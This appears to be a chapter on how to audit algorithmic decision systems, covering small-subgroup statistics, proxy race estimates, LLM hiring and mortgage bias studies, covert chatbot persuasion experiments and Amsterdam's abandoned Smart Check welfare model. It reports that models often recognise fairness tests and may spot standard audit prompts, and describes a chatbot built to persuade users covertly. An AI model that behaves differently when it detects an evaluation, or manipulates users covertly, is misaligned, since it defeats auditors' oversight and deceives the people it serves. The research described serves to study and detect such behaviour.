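Audits often have little data on some groups. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' medical risks, covers 78 subgroups with a median size of 308 patients. The smallest, uninsured black patients, has 30. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares error rates only for groups with at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. Even so, one of its comparisons between racial groups depends on 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in the other.

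*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that a group of a few people may never provide conclusive evidence of bias, however large the disparity looks. Some fairness measures therefore allow larger gaps in smaller groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes one, by Kearns and colleagues, that multiplies a group's gap by its share of the population. By that measure, a 40-point gap for 1% of the population counts the same as a 2-point gap for 20%. This weighting makes the statistics easier, but it gives the least protection to the smallest groups, whose members may need it most.

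A better approach is to report the interval and the number of cases, and to say "not enough data" when the data can't rule out a serious disparity. The auditor can then pool several years of records or read the individual files. Reading thirty files is enough to notice that the model keeps flagging people for the same bad reason, even though thirty is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

The truth about a case is often missing too. A city that investigates only the people its model flags never learns how much fraud it missed. The missing data hardly affects the false positive rate when fraud is rare. If the city wrongly assumed that everyone it didn't investigate in group B was honest, it would calculate a rate of 14.8% instead of 15%. But it couldn't calculate a false negative rate.

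The usual remedy is to investigate some people at random, as the IRS does. Elzayn and colleagues could test other ways of choosing whom to audit because they had nearly 72,000 random audits. A city would struggle to carry out that many. If it investigated a random 500 of the 1,635 people in group B whom the model did not flag, it would find only about six of the 20 missed fraudsters. Random checks also burden honest people, so the city should keep paying people while it investigates them.

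### When nobody has recorded the protected trait

The auditor has assumed so far that the records show who is in group B. But many organisations don't collect data on ethnicity, religion or disability, sometimes because the law discourages it. EU law makes an exception for bias testing, now in Article 4a of the AI Act, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. An auditor who relies on this exception should therefore record why a less intrusive test wouldn't work.

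American researchers often estimate race from a person's surname and neighbourhood. Elzayn and colleagues also used first names. These estimates can be good enough for most individuals and still distort the comparison between groups. In the fraud example, if the estimate puts a random 10% of each group in the other group, the false positive rate appears to be 5.3% in A and 11.9% in B, so the measured gap shrinks from 10 points to less than 7.

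The mistakes are rarely random, though. If the method identifies members of group B best in segregated districts, and the model flags people in those districts most, the gap will look too large. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites research showing that accurate estimates of race don't necessarily produce accurate estimates of disparity. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites work in which the result depended heavily on an arbitrary choice, such as the probability required to assign someone to a group.

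Elzayn and colleagues dealt with this by estimating a range, from 2.9 to 4.7, instead of a single figure. They also matched some taxpayers to records in which people had stated their own race, to check the assumptions behind the range. A city could do something similar on a small scale by asking a random sample of claimants for their ethnicity, though those who choose to answer may not be typical.

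### Language models in hiring and lending

For language models that screen job applicants, researchers usually avoid the problem of missing data by testing the model on fictitious CVs, a method borrowed from social science. This paired test measures whether the model treats otherwise identical applicants differently, but it can't measure error rates because an invented applicant has no true outcome. A system can therefore pass and still be unfair. A paired test would have found nothing at the IRS, for example, because two tax returns that differ only in the taxpayer's race look the same to the agency.

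In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited candidates with typically white names to a phone screen 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically black names. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of black names. Most of the later models also favoured women.

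In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that the measured gap between groups can depend on how realistic the test is. With a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed little bias. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in favour of black and female candidates. A white man who loses an interview this way has also been treated unequally. The models' written justifications sounded neutral, so an auditor who read only those would have missed the bias.

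Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 comparisons showed a significant difference between groups after correction for multiple comparisons. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured. When asked what an obvious test was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They always ranked candidates who differed only in name as equal, but this is weak evidence of fairness because they did the same for candidates who differed only in a hobby. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on lists of candidates whose qualifications varied, which the models rarely identified as tests. They also planted known biases in some results to check their method, which reliably found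 large biases but not small ones.

Results also depend on the question the model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. Every model gave men a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of the gap came from wording, because the team had described the men in terms such as "technical" and the women in terms such as "understanding". When both versions used the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

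The largest gaps come from a study of mortgages, *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). It gave four small open models 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model saw every application twice, once with its own neighbourhood's details and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income. Three of the models rejected the original version significantly more often. Among applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered copies. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not consistently reduce the gap.

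The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made almost the same decisions for both versions, so an auditor who checked only approvals would have passed it. But when it rejected both, it tended to list more reasons for the version with the minority neighbourhood, which would give those applicants more to fix before they reapplied.

These models are much weaker than the best ones available in 2026, lenders had already rejected all the applications, and two of the state-level comparisons used fewer than 60 pairs. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often AI lenders discriminate. They are more useful alongside Gao and colleagues' results, because the same Llama model that was harshest on minority neighbourhoods had the strongest preference for black names in hiring. Certifying a language model as unbiased in general therefore makes little sense. An auditor should test the prompt, format and kind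 of decision that the employer or bank actually uses, and test again when any of them changes.

### What each kind of access allows

Anyone who can send a system inputs and see its answers can run a paired test, but finding out how many real people it treats unfairly, or why, requires more access.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Change one detail and compare the answers | Error rates among real people, and usually the cause of a gap |
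| Records of real cases and their outcomes | Calculate error rates and calibration for each group | Outcomes that nobody investigated |
| Training data, code and the model's internals | Look for the cause of a gap, and test a repair | How staff use the results |
| Documents and interviews | Find out what the system predicts, who chose the cut-off and which groups the developer tested | Whether the system behaves as described |

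*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit. Query access works on any kind of model and lets the auditor see what the system does instead of what its maker says about it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more. The health-care case supports both positions. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that outsiders can often document a disparity but can only guess at its cause without the training data and the quantity the algorithm predicts.

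Access to a model's internals also allows repairs that prompts can't make. Karvonen and Marks located the patterns of activity inside open models that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models ran. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, with only a small loss of general ability. A commercial model's public interface doesn't provide the access this method requires.

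Documents are the easiest evidence to examine and sometimes the most revealing. A thoughtful auditor would have known where to look after reading a single line stating that an algorithm predicts cost. But Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming, and that many systems lack effective logs.

Companies and agencies have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors publish. The IRS showed Elzayn's team how it selects taxpayers to audit, but restricted what they could disclose so that people couldn't use the details to avoid being selected. This was a reasonable compromise because the public still learned the size of the disparity and its likely cause.

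An auditor who can get only one thing beyond query access should usually ask for records of real cases, because nobody can calculate a false positive rate without them. For the fraud model, the city owns those records, so the developer can't withhold them as a trade secret.

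## Gathering evidence of harm that appears only in use

The city can use its records to check how often its fraud model flags honest claimants, but not to find families who never applied for benefits because a neighbour's payments had stopped. Dependence on a chatbot, shifts in public opinion and pollution are just as hard to find by testing a model on its own, because they depend on how people use it and how many do.

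### Three levels of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three levels at which an evaluator can look for harm. Its main example is false information, but the levels also apply to the city's model.

| Level | A chatbot that gets facts wrong | The city's fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the system does in tests | How often it makes errors | How often it flags honest claimants |
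| Human interaction: what happens when people use it | Whether users believe the errors | Whether caseworkers overrule bad flags |
| Systemic impact: what happens to society, the economy or the environment | Whether people lose trust in the news | Whether eligible families stop applying |

A bad result at one level doesn't always lead to harm at the next. A chatbot can make many errors and mislead almost nobody if its users check its answers. But an effect too small to notice in any one user can matter when millions of people use the product.

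Weidinger's team at Google DeepMind collected the safety evaluations it knew of in October 2023. Most covered capability, and few covered the other two levels. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) reports that organisations still lack evidence about what happens once they put AI to use.

Evidence of harm that appears only in use takes time to collect. *CIRCLE* (2026) attributes the psychological harms linked to over-reliance on chatbots to cumulative use rather than any single output. An auditor studying dependence would therefore have to follow users for months. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) says that evaluators should ultimately relate a model's behaviour to validated outcomes in people. For example, counting how often a chatbot flatters its users doesn't show whether they see their friends less.

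### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Controlled experiments are the best way to establish cause, because chance decides who gets which version of a system and the groups should otherwise be alike. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks:

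- **Covert persuasion:** the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- **Control:** the chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Open persuasion:** people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

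| Shift in the intended direction | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations, a measure of how much opinions vary | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| In support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue its position on basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income.

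Low exposure explains only part of the result. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those people, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably less persuasive than a full argument. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

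### What an auditor could conclude from the experiment

Persuasion in a staged conversation is a poor guide to persuasion in ordinary use. An auditor who measured a 21-point shift in the laboratory would be badly wrong to predict the same shift among voters. The auditor also needs to know how often such conversations happen and how long the effect lasts. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Participants' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later.

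The auditor could not conclude that covert persuasion is harmless, because the 95% confidence interval for the one-point shift runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. That range is consistent with no effect, but also with a shift large enough to decide a close election.

It is also unclear how far the result applies elsewhere. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, so persuasion may have been easier than usual. But they also told the chatbot to be discreet and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive or have it raise politics more often.

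The experiment also doesn't show whether any commercial chatbot is doing this. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could check by sending a chatbot the same prompts over time and looking for a rise in political content. Auditors would need to choose their prompts carefully, because the covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who read 20 of them at random would have an even chance of seeing no mention of it, and one who read 100 would have a 3% chance. Questions about jobs and money would reveal it sooner, though a model might recognise a standard set of prompts as a test.

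### Records, complaints and donated conversations

An auditor can't ethically stop some families' benefits at random to see the effect, so most evidence about harm in use has to come from what has already happened. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes two cases where records revealed harm that a test of the software would have missed.

The research group LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments that a rural jobs programme had made through India's national identity system. It documented delays and rejected payments, broken down by caste. In Buenos Aires, civil liberties groups went to court over a facial recognition system that the law restricted to finding fugitives. Experts appointed through the case found that users had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, a misuse that could have occurred even if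 the system had matched every face correctly.

Records help only if the auditor can get them. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link people's records, but was denied access and could publish only its method and its human rights findings.

Complaints and incident databases are easier to obtain and are good for discovering kinds of harm nobody had thought of. They can't show how common a harm is, since they include only cases that someone noticed and reported. The city could estimate that better by phoning a random sample of the people its model flagged, whether or not they had complained.

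Chatbot companies hold the records of their users' conversations, but users can often download their own and donate them to an auditor. Velez and colleagues had access to conversations because they ran the platform. They replayed people's earlier conversations with the covert instruction switched on and counted how often the chatbot would have brought up basic income. The third of users with the highest predicted rate later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest. An auditor could similarly replay donated conversations through an old and a new version of a chatbot and compare the answers.

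The weakness of this method is that people choose whether to donate their transcripts, and those who talk to a chatbot all night may be the least willing to do so.

### Comparing places before and after

To find out whether the fraud model deters people from claiming benefits, an auditor could compare applications before and after its introduction. But applications also fall when unemployment falls. A similar city without the model helps to separate the two:

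| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with the model | 10,000 | 8,800 | −1,200 |
| Similar city without it | 10,000 | 9,500 | −500 |

In this invented example, an auditor who made only a before-and-after comparison would attribute all 1,200 missing applications to the model. Comparison with the second city suggests that 500 of them would have disappeared anyway, which leaves 700. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that application numbers would have changed in the same way in both cities without the model, so the auditor should check whether they did so in earlier years.

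Even then, the auditor doesn't know who the 700 are. Some may be fraudsters whom the model rightly deterred. A survey of eligible families who haven't applied would help to settle that.

Velez and colleagues gave the economics story and suggested topics to every group, so they had to make a cruder comparison within their own experiment. They estimated that reaching the same number of people without the story and topics would have taken 11 more weeks. This estimate assumes the earlier pace would have continued, which nobody can check. A city can avoid this problem by introducing its model in a few randomly chosen districts first.

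### Interviews with staff and affected people

Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse. Eticas, the auditing organisation that published *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, interviewed its developers and clinical staff and analysed 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were right for 68% of the men it flagged and 39% of the women. Among patients of that age who deteriorated, it was also more likely to miss women than men.

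An auditor can't tell from numbers like these what a nurse does when a warning appears. She might rush to the bedside, or she might have learned to ignore the alarm. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the audit also examined how the system fitted into clinical decisions and suggested ways to preserve staff's professional judgement. Each hospital's medical team negotiates its own thresholds for triggering a warning, so an auditor would need to repeat the interviews at other hospitals.

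Interviewers get better answers by asking about particular cases. A caseworker who says she "always uses her own judgement" may struggle to remember the last time she overruled the fraud model. Staff also need confidentiality, since they may be criticising a system their employer bought. To reach people who have stopped claiming, the auditor must look outside the city's files, for example at food banks and advice centres.

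### The Impact-AI method

Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters!*, turn interviews and documents into a full audit procedure. It covers AI projects already in use, mainly ones that claim to serve the public interest or sustainability. The authors work at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin and developed the method with Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good, which audits companies' contribution to the public interest. As they described it in January 2026, an audit has three phases:

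1. **Preparation.** The auditors obtain the project's agreement, read its documents, speak to independent experts in its field and adapt their questions.
2. **Interviews.** They hold at least four, two with the project's organisational lead and two with its technical lead. The 218 questions cover its purpose, governance, data, model, finances, and social and environmental effects.
3. **Assessment.** They sort the answers by topic and rate the project on 32 criteria, using a five-colour scale from green to red.

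The method has since changed. The project's web page, HIIG's *Impact AI*, lists seven steps and 25 criteria, along with plans for about three case studies a year. The first published case study examines software from the British organisation Full Fact. The software monitors the media for claims worth checking, and people do the checking. In *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple*, Züger told Döbereiner that the team had also audited a project on democratic opinion formation.

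Auditors can expose weak reasoning by asking why a project needs AI at all, what went wrong, and what evidence supports its claims of success. The last question is hard for many projects to answer. For example, Full Fact reports that its tool found the relevant part of a two-hour podcast containing vaccine misinformation. That is evidence that the tool can find a dubious claim, but not that fewer listeners believed it.

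However, the auditors mostly assess evidence that a project already has. They don't set up a comparison group or measure public opinion themselves, so they can find that proof of a benefit is missing but would struggle to supply it. The core interviews are all with people who run the project, and auditors speak to users and affected people only if they consider it necessary and relevant. Participation is voluntary, so auditors are unlikely to examine the most harmful systems. The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. To make them more consistent, Züger and colleagues plan to describe best and worst cases for each criterion.

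The environmental criteria have a similar weakness. Auditors rate whether a project has "sufficiently considered" its energy use, emissions and materials, but a team could consider these carefully and still use a lot of electricity.

### Measuring pollution

An auditor needs meter readings to measure pollution. A policy paper from the Bundesumweltministerium, Germany's environment ministry, recommends that data centres disclose independently audited figures from twelve months of operation instead of design estimates. A full year matters because cooling takes more energy in summer.

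Outsiders in the EU can't easily get figures on the energy and water use of individual data centres. According to AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, the European Commission keeps them secret under a provision it copied from a proposal by Microsoft and an industry lobby group. An auditor therefore depends on the operator's cooperation.

Claims that AI helps the environment need checking too. A study that Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) published with other environmental groups found that such claims tend to rest on weak evidence. It found no case where a consumer product such as ChatGPT had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. The groups are campaigners, but companies that advertise emissions cuts should still be able to document them.

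An AI system can save resources on a task without reducing an organisation's total consumption. Züger gives the example of a company that uses AI to save resources in one part of its business, then expands another part and consumes more. Auditors should therefore record an organisation's total consumption before and after it adopts a system, as well as the saving on each task.

### When consultation becomes a formality

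Interviews give the auditor information, but consultation should also give affected people some influence over the system. The amount of influence varies widely. The city could invite claimants to comment on its fraud model, promise a written answer to each proposal, or give their representatives a vote on when payments stop.

EU law leaves deployers to gather most of the evidence of harm that appears only in use. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that affected communities should help shape a system's objectives before it goes into use, not just report harm afterwards.

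Consultation can become a formality before anyone has met a claimant. Australian government guidance, *Purpose and expected benefits*, suggests that agencies hold a workshop or brainstorm with a diverse team to identify who may be affected. This is a sensible start, but a team that stops there will miss groups it knows nothing about. Consultation can also come too late. If the city has already signed the contract, claimants may get to discuss the wording of the city's letters but not whether payments should stop before an investigation.

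Impact-AI's auditors ask the project for an example of how affected people's views influenced its work. The auditor should ask the people consulted the same question, since they may remember things differently. It also helps to ask for a list of the proposals those people made, with the city's decision and reasons next to each. The list will show whether the city rejected every proposal that would have cost money.

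### Separating the system from the policy around it

Suppose the auditor finds that 10% of honest claimants in the city give up their benefits within a year. The vendor blames the city for stopping payments during investigations, and the city blames the model. If the city had tried each combination in similar districts, the results might look like this:

| Honest claimants who give up | Payments continue during checks | Payments stop at once |
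|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers choose whom to check | 2% | 6% |
| The model chooses whom to check | 3% | 10% |

Stopping payments adds 4 percentage points on its own, and the model adds 1. Together they add 8, so 3 points arise only from the combination, perhaps because the model flags more honest people and each flag now cuts off a family's income. It makes no sense to assign those 3 points to either the vendor or the city, but the city can still tell which change would help more. Continuing payments would reduce the figure from 10% to 3%, while dropping the model would reduce it only to 6%.

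Few auditors will have four such districts. An easier test is to give caseworkers old case files, show the model's score on a random half, and ask whether they would stop payments. If caseworkers are much harsher on high-scoring cases when they can see the score, the model is influencing them. They may be more careful than usual during an exercise, so the test could understate the effect.

The auditor should also ask who set the system's objective, as with the US tax agency's choice of what to predict. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want auditors to count the burdens an institution shifts onto the public. If the fraud model saves the city 1,000 hours but claimants spend 5,000 hours collecting documents to clear their names, the efficiency gain comes from the city's decision about who does the work.

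Sometimes the available records can't separate the system's effects from the institution's. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of a Latin American model that scored 3.9 million children for risk. Like the county's screening tool, it predicted separation from the family instead of harm, and separation depended partly on judges' decisions and the child protection agency's capacity. Children with a relative who had passed through the agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Children in those families may be in more danger, or the agency may watch them more closely. The agency's own records can't show which, so an auditor would need evidence about families it has never dealt with, such as a confidential survey or hospital data.

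## Deciding whether the system should be used, and reporting the decision

After reviewing the evidence, the city can use its fraud model as it is, use it with conditions, redesign it or abandon it. Some findings nearly determine the choice. If the model finds no more fraud than caseworkers do, the city has little reason to keep it. If it wrongly flags many people in one group because of bad training data, a redesign may be worth trying.

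Mixed results make the decision harder, and conditional use is tempting because it lets everyone postpone the argument. A condition is useful only if someone can tell when the city has broken it, and "monitor for bias" is too vague for that. The city could instead promise to keep paying people during investigations, have a named manager check each group's false positive rate every three months, and stop using the model if any group's rate exceeds a limit set in advance, such as 8%.

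Amsterdam tried a redesign, then a pilot, and then abandoned its welfare model, all within two years of the first bias tests.

### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

The Dutch had good reason to be careful. A national algorithm to detect childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

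Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later investigated the project together. Their article, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), draws on several versions of the model and on interviews with the people who built it and those who opposed it.

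In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or turn up at their home. In more than half of these cases, the investigators find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people, and find real errors in a larger share of the applications it flagged. The city predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and thought up to 125 people would avoid debt collection.

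Smart Check scored each application using 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain.

The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two problems with this data. Caseworkers may have judged some groups more harshly, and the model could learn to do the same. Also, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

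### The claimants' council says no

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefits recipients and advocates. Officials first presented the plan to it in the autumn of 2021.

In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory and that processing so much personal data to catch a few irregularities was disproportionate (it put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%). It also objected that the city was running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

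The team removed age and some other variables in response. This dealt with one objection, but changing the variables could not answer the complaint that the whole project was disproportionate, and the council soon stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the full council would ever have supported Smart Check. The city says citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the model's development. That is fair with regard to the variables, but the city continued the project even though the council had asked it to stop.

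### The first bias tests and the correction

To test the model for bias, the city first had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports give these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
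| Wrongly flagged people as a share of those with nothing to investigate (the false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row, but harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the measure in the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

That choice understated the problem for applicants who had done nothing wrong. The gap is about 30% by the city's measure and 70% by the false positive rate. Even if the city had brought both groups to 13.7%, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant. The city's choice was defensible, but testing could not have settled it because it was a judgment about whose burden counts.

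For its first trial, in May 2022, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators then rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before they automate a job. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction.

The team then reweighted the training data. Among applications with errors, it gave less weight to those from people of non-Western nationality and more to those from people of Western nationality. It did the reverse for applications without errors. When the team tested the model again, it wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often. The team's internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

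The correction widened the gap in the second row of the table, as tends to happen when groups have different base rates. It also increased the disparity for parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

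### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, this time with real consequences. Members of the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month when it was due to start. The bias came back, pointing the other way:

| Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch applicants | Women |
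| First model, 2022 | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30%, and people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as others | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, on the same applications | Roughly equal | Men, about as before |
| Corrected model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

The journalists also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city later said it hadn't checked for this.

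The journalists and the city disagree about whether the model worked. The journalists report that it flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at picking the right ones. The city says it appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

One problem was the lack of a proper comparison in the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. Staff did check what the model flagged, but someone who knows that a computer has flagged a file isn't judging it independently. Amsterdam could have avoided this by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers alone.

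The pilot was also small. Suppose it had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1 percentage point higher for men to 5 points higher for women. So "the model was biased in the pilot" and "the bias analysis was inconclusive" can both be reasonable descriptions of similar numbers.

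Lighthouse Reports think the system produced so many flags simply because the cut-off was too low, and that the city could easily have raised it. They found the reversal of the bias much harder to explain.

### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. De Koning and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, though de Koning accepted that the city couldn't "definitely" say it was not discriminating.

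Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. It had been allowed only on the condition that it would not cause unintended discrimination, and the city could not be certain of meeting that condition. He later told the city council that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very hard to justify, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The council agreed with his decision in April 2024. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

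The tests informed this decision without making it:

| Question | What the tests could show | What someone had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model fair? | How often it wrongly flagged people in each group | Which measure of fairness to use, and for which groups |
| How sure must the city be? | That discrimination could not be ruled out | Whether that doubt was enough to stop |
| Is it better than the alternative? | That caseworkers were biased as well | Whether to hold a model to a higher standard than staff |
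| Is it worth doing? | That any gain in accuracy was doubtful | Whether to screen applicants this way even if it worked |

Stopping was reasonable because the benefit was doubtful and the team couldn't rule out a risk of discrimination. But stopping sent applicants back to a process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called it "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and then postponed it several times. A city that abandons a model should set conditions for whatever replaces it, including a date for testing the replacement.

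### Whether an auditor may question a system's purpose

The Participation Council would have objected even if the pilot had gone perfectly, because it thought the city shouldn't be screening poor people in this way at all. Should an auditor consider that kind of objection?

Ragnedda and Ruiu propose a "power test", in which auditors ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest the results. They warn that audits without this test can lead to "bias laundering", in which an institution turns a political choice into a technical target, the auditor checks the target, and the choice reaches the public with the auditor's approval.

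Officials defined the problem Smart Check was meant to solve as finding incorrect welfare applications. De Zwart asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. Neither alternative would have come up in a bias test.

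Control is less of a worry, because Amsterdam built the model itself and could switch it off. If the city had bought the system, Ragnedda and Ruiu would want the auditor to check whether the contract let the city leave without losing essential data or services. But even an in-house model can shift power from claimants to officials. Henk Kroon, who helps Amsterdam's welfare recipients, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls".

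An obvious objection is that voters elect politicians, not auditors, to make these choices. Public auditors already work under a similar limit. Draft guidelines from INTOSAI (2024), the international organisation of national audit offices, encourage them to evaluate public policies but forbid political interference. Ragnedda and Ruiu accept that auditors should not decide policy, but argue that a system's objective is already a policy choice and that treating it as a technical specification only protects it from scrutiny.

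They are right about that, but the disagreement shrinks once we separate investigating a purpose from ruling on it. An auditor could have reported that Amsterdam hadn't shown the model to be better than caseworkers, that the claimants' own advisory body opposed it, and that elected councillors had never voted on it. Anyone can check those statements. Whether a fair and accurate model should screen welfare applicants can't be checked in the same way, and an auditor who answered that question would only add another unelected opinion. A veto over purposes would also give auditors a good deal of power, often while the organisation they were auditing was paying them.

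Leaving the question to elected bodies only works if they get to answer it. IJmker felt that the council was "being informed" about Smart Check. In October 2023, after the pilot but before the decision to stop, the city's mayor and aldermen replied to a critical report on algorithms by the local Court of Audit, an independent public auditor. In their reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), they accepted that they should decide on the fairness of algorithms themselves, and discuss with the council how certain the city must be that a system is unbiased. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* quotes another municipal audit director, Marjolein van Asselt, who told councillors that politicians, not officials, must set the policy framework for AI. In both cases, the auditors could recommend that politicians make these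 decisions without taking a side on any particular system.

A private company has no such body to refer the question to. Job applicants whom a supermarket chain's hiring tool rejects have no vote on the chain's board. The auditor should still record who chose the tool's objective and which alternatives they considered, and the chain should show this record to its workers' representatives as well as its managers.

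### What others need to find in an audit report

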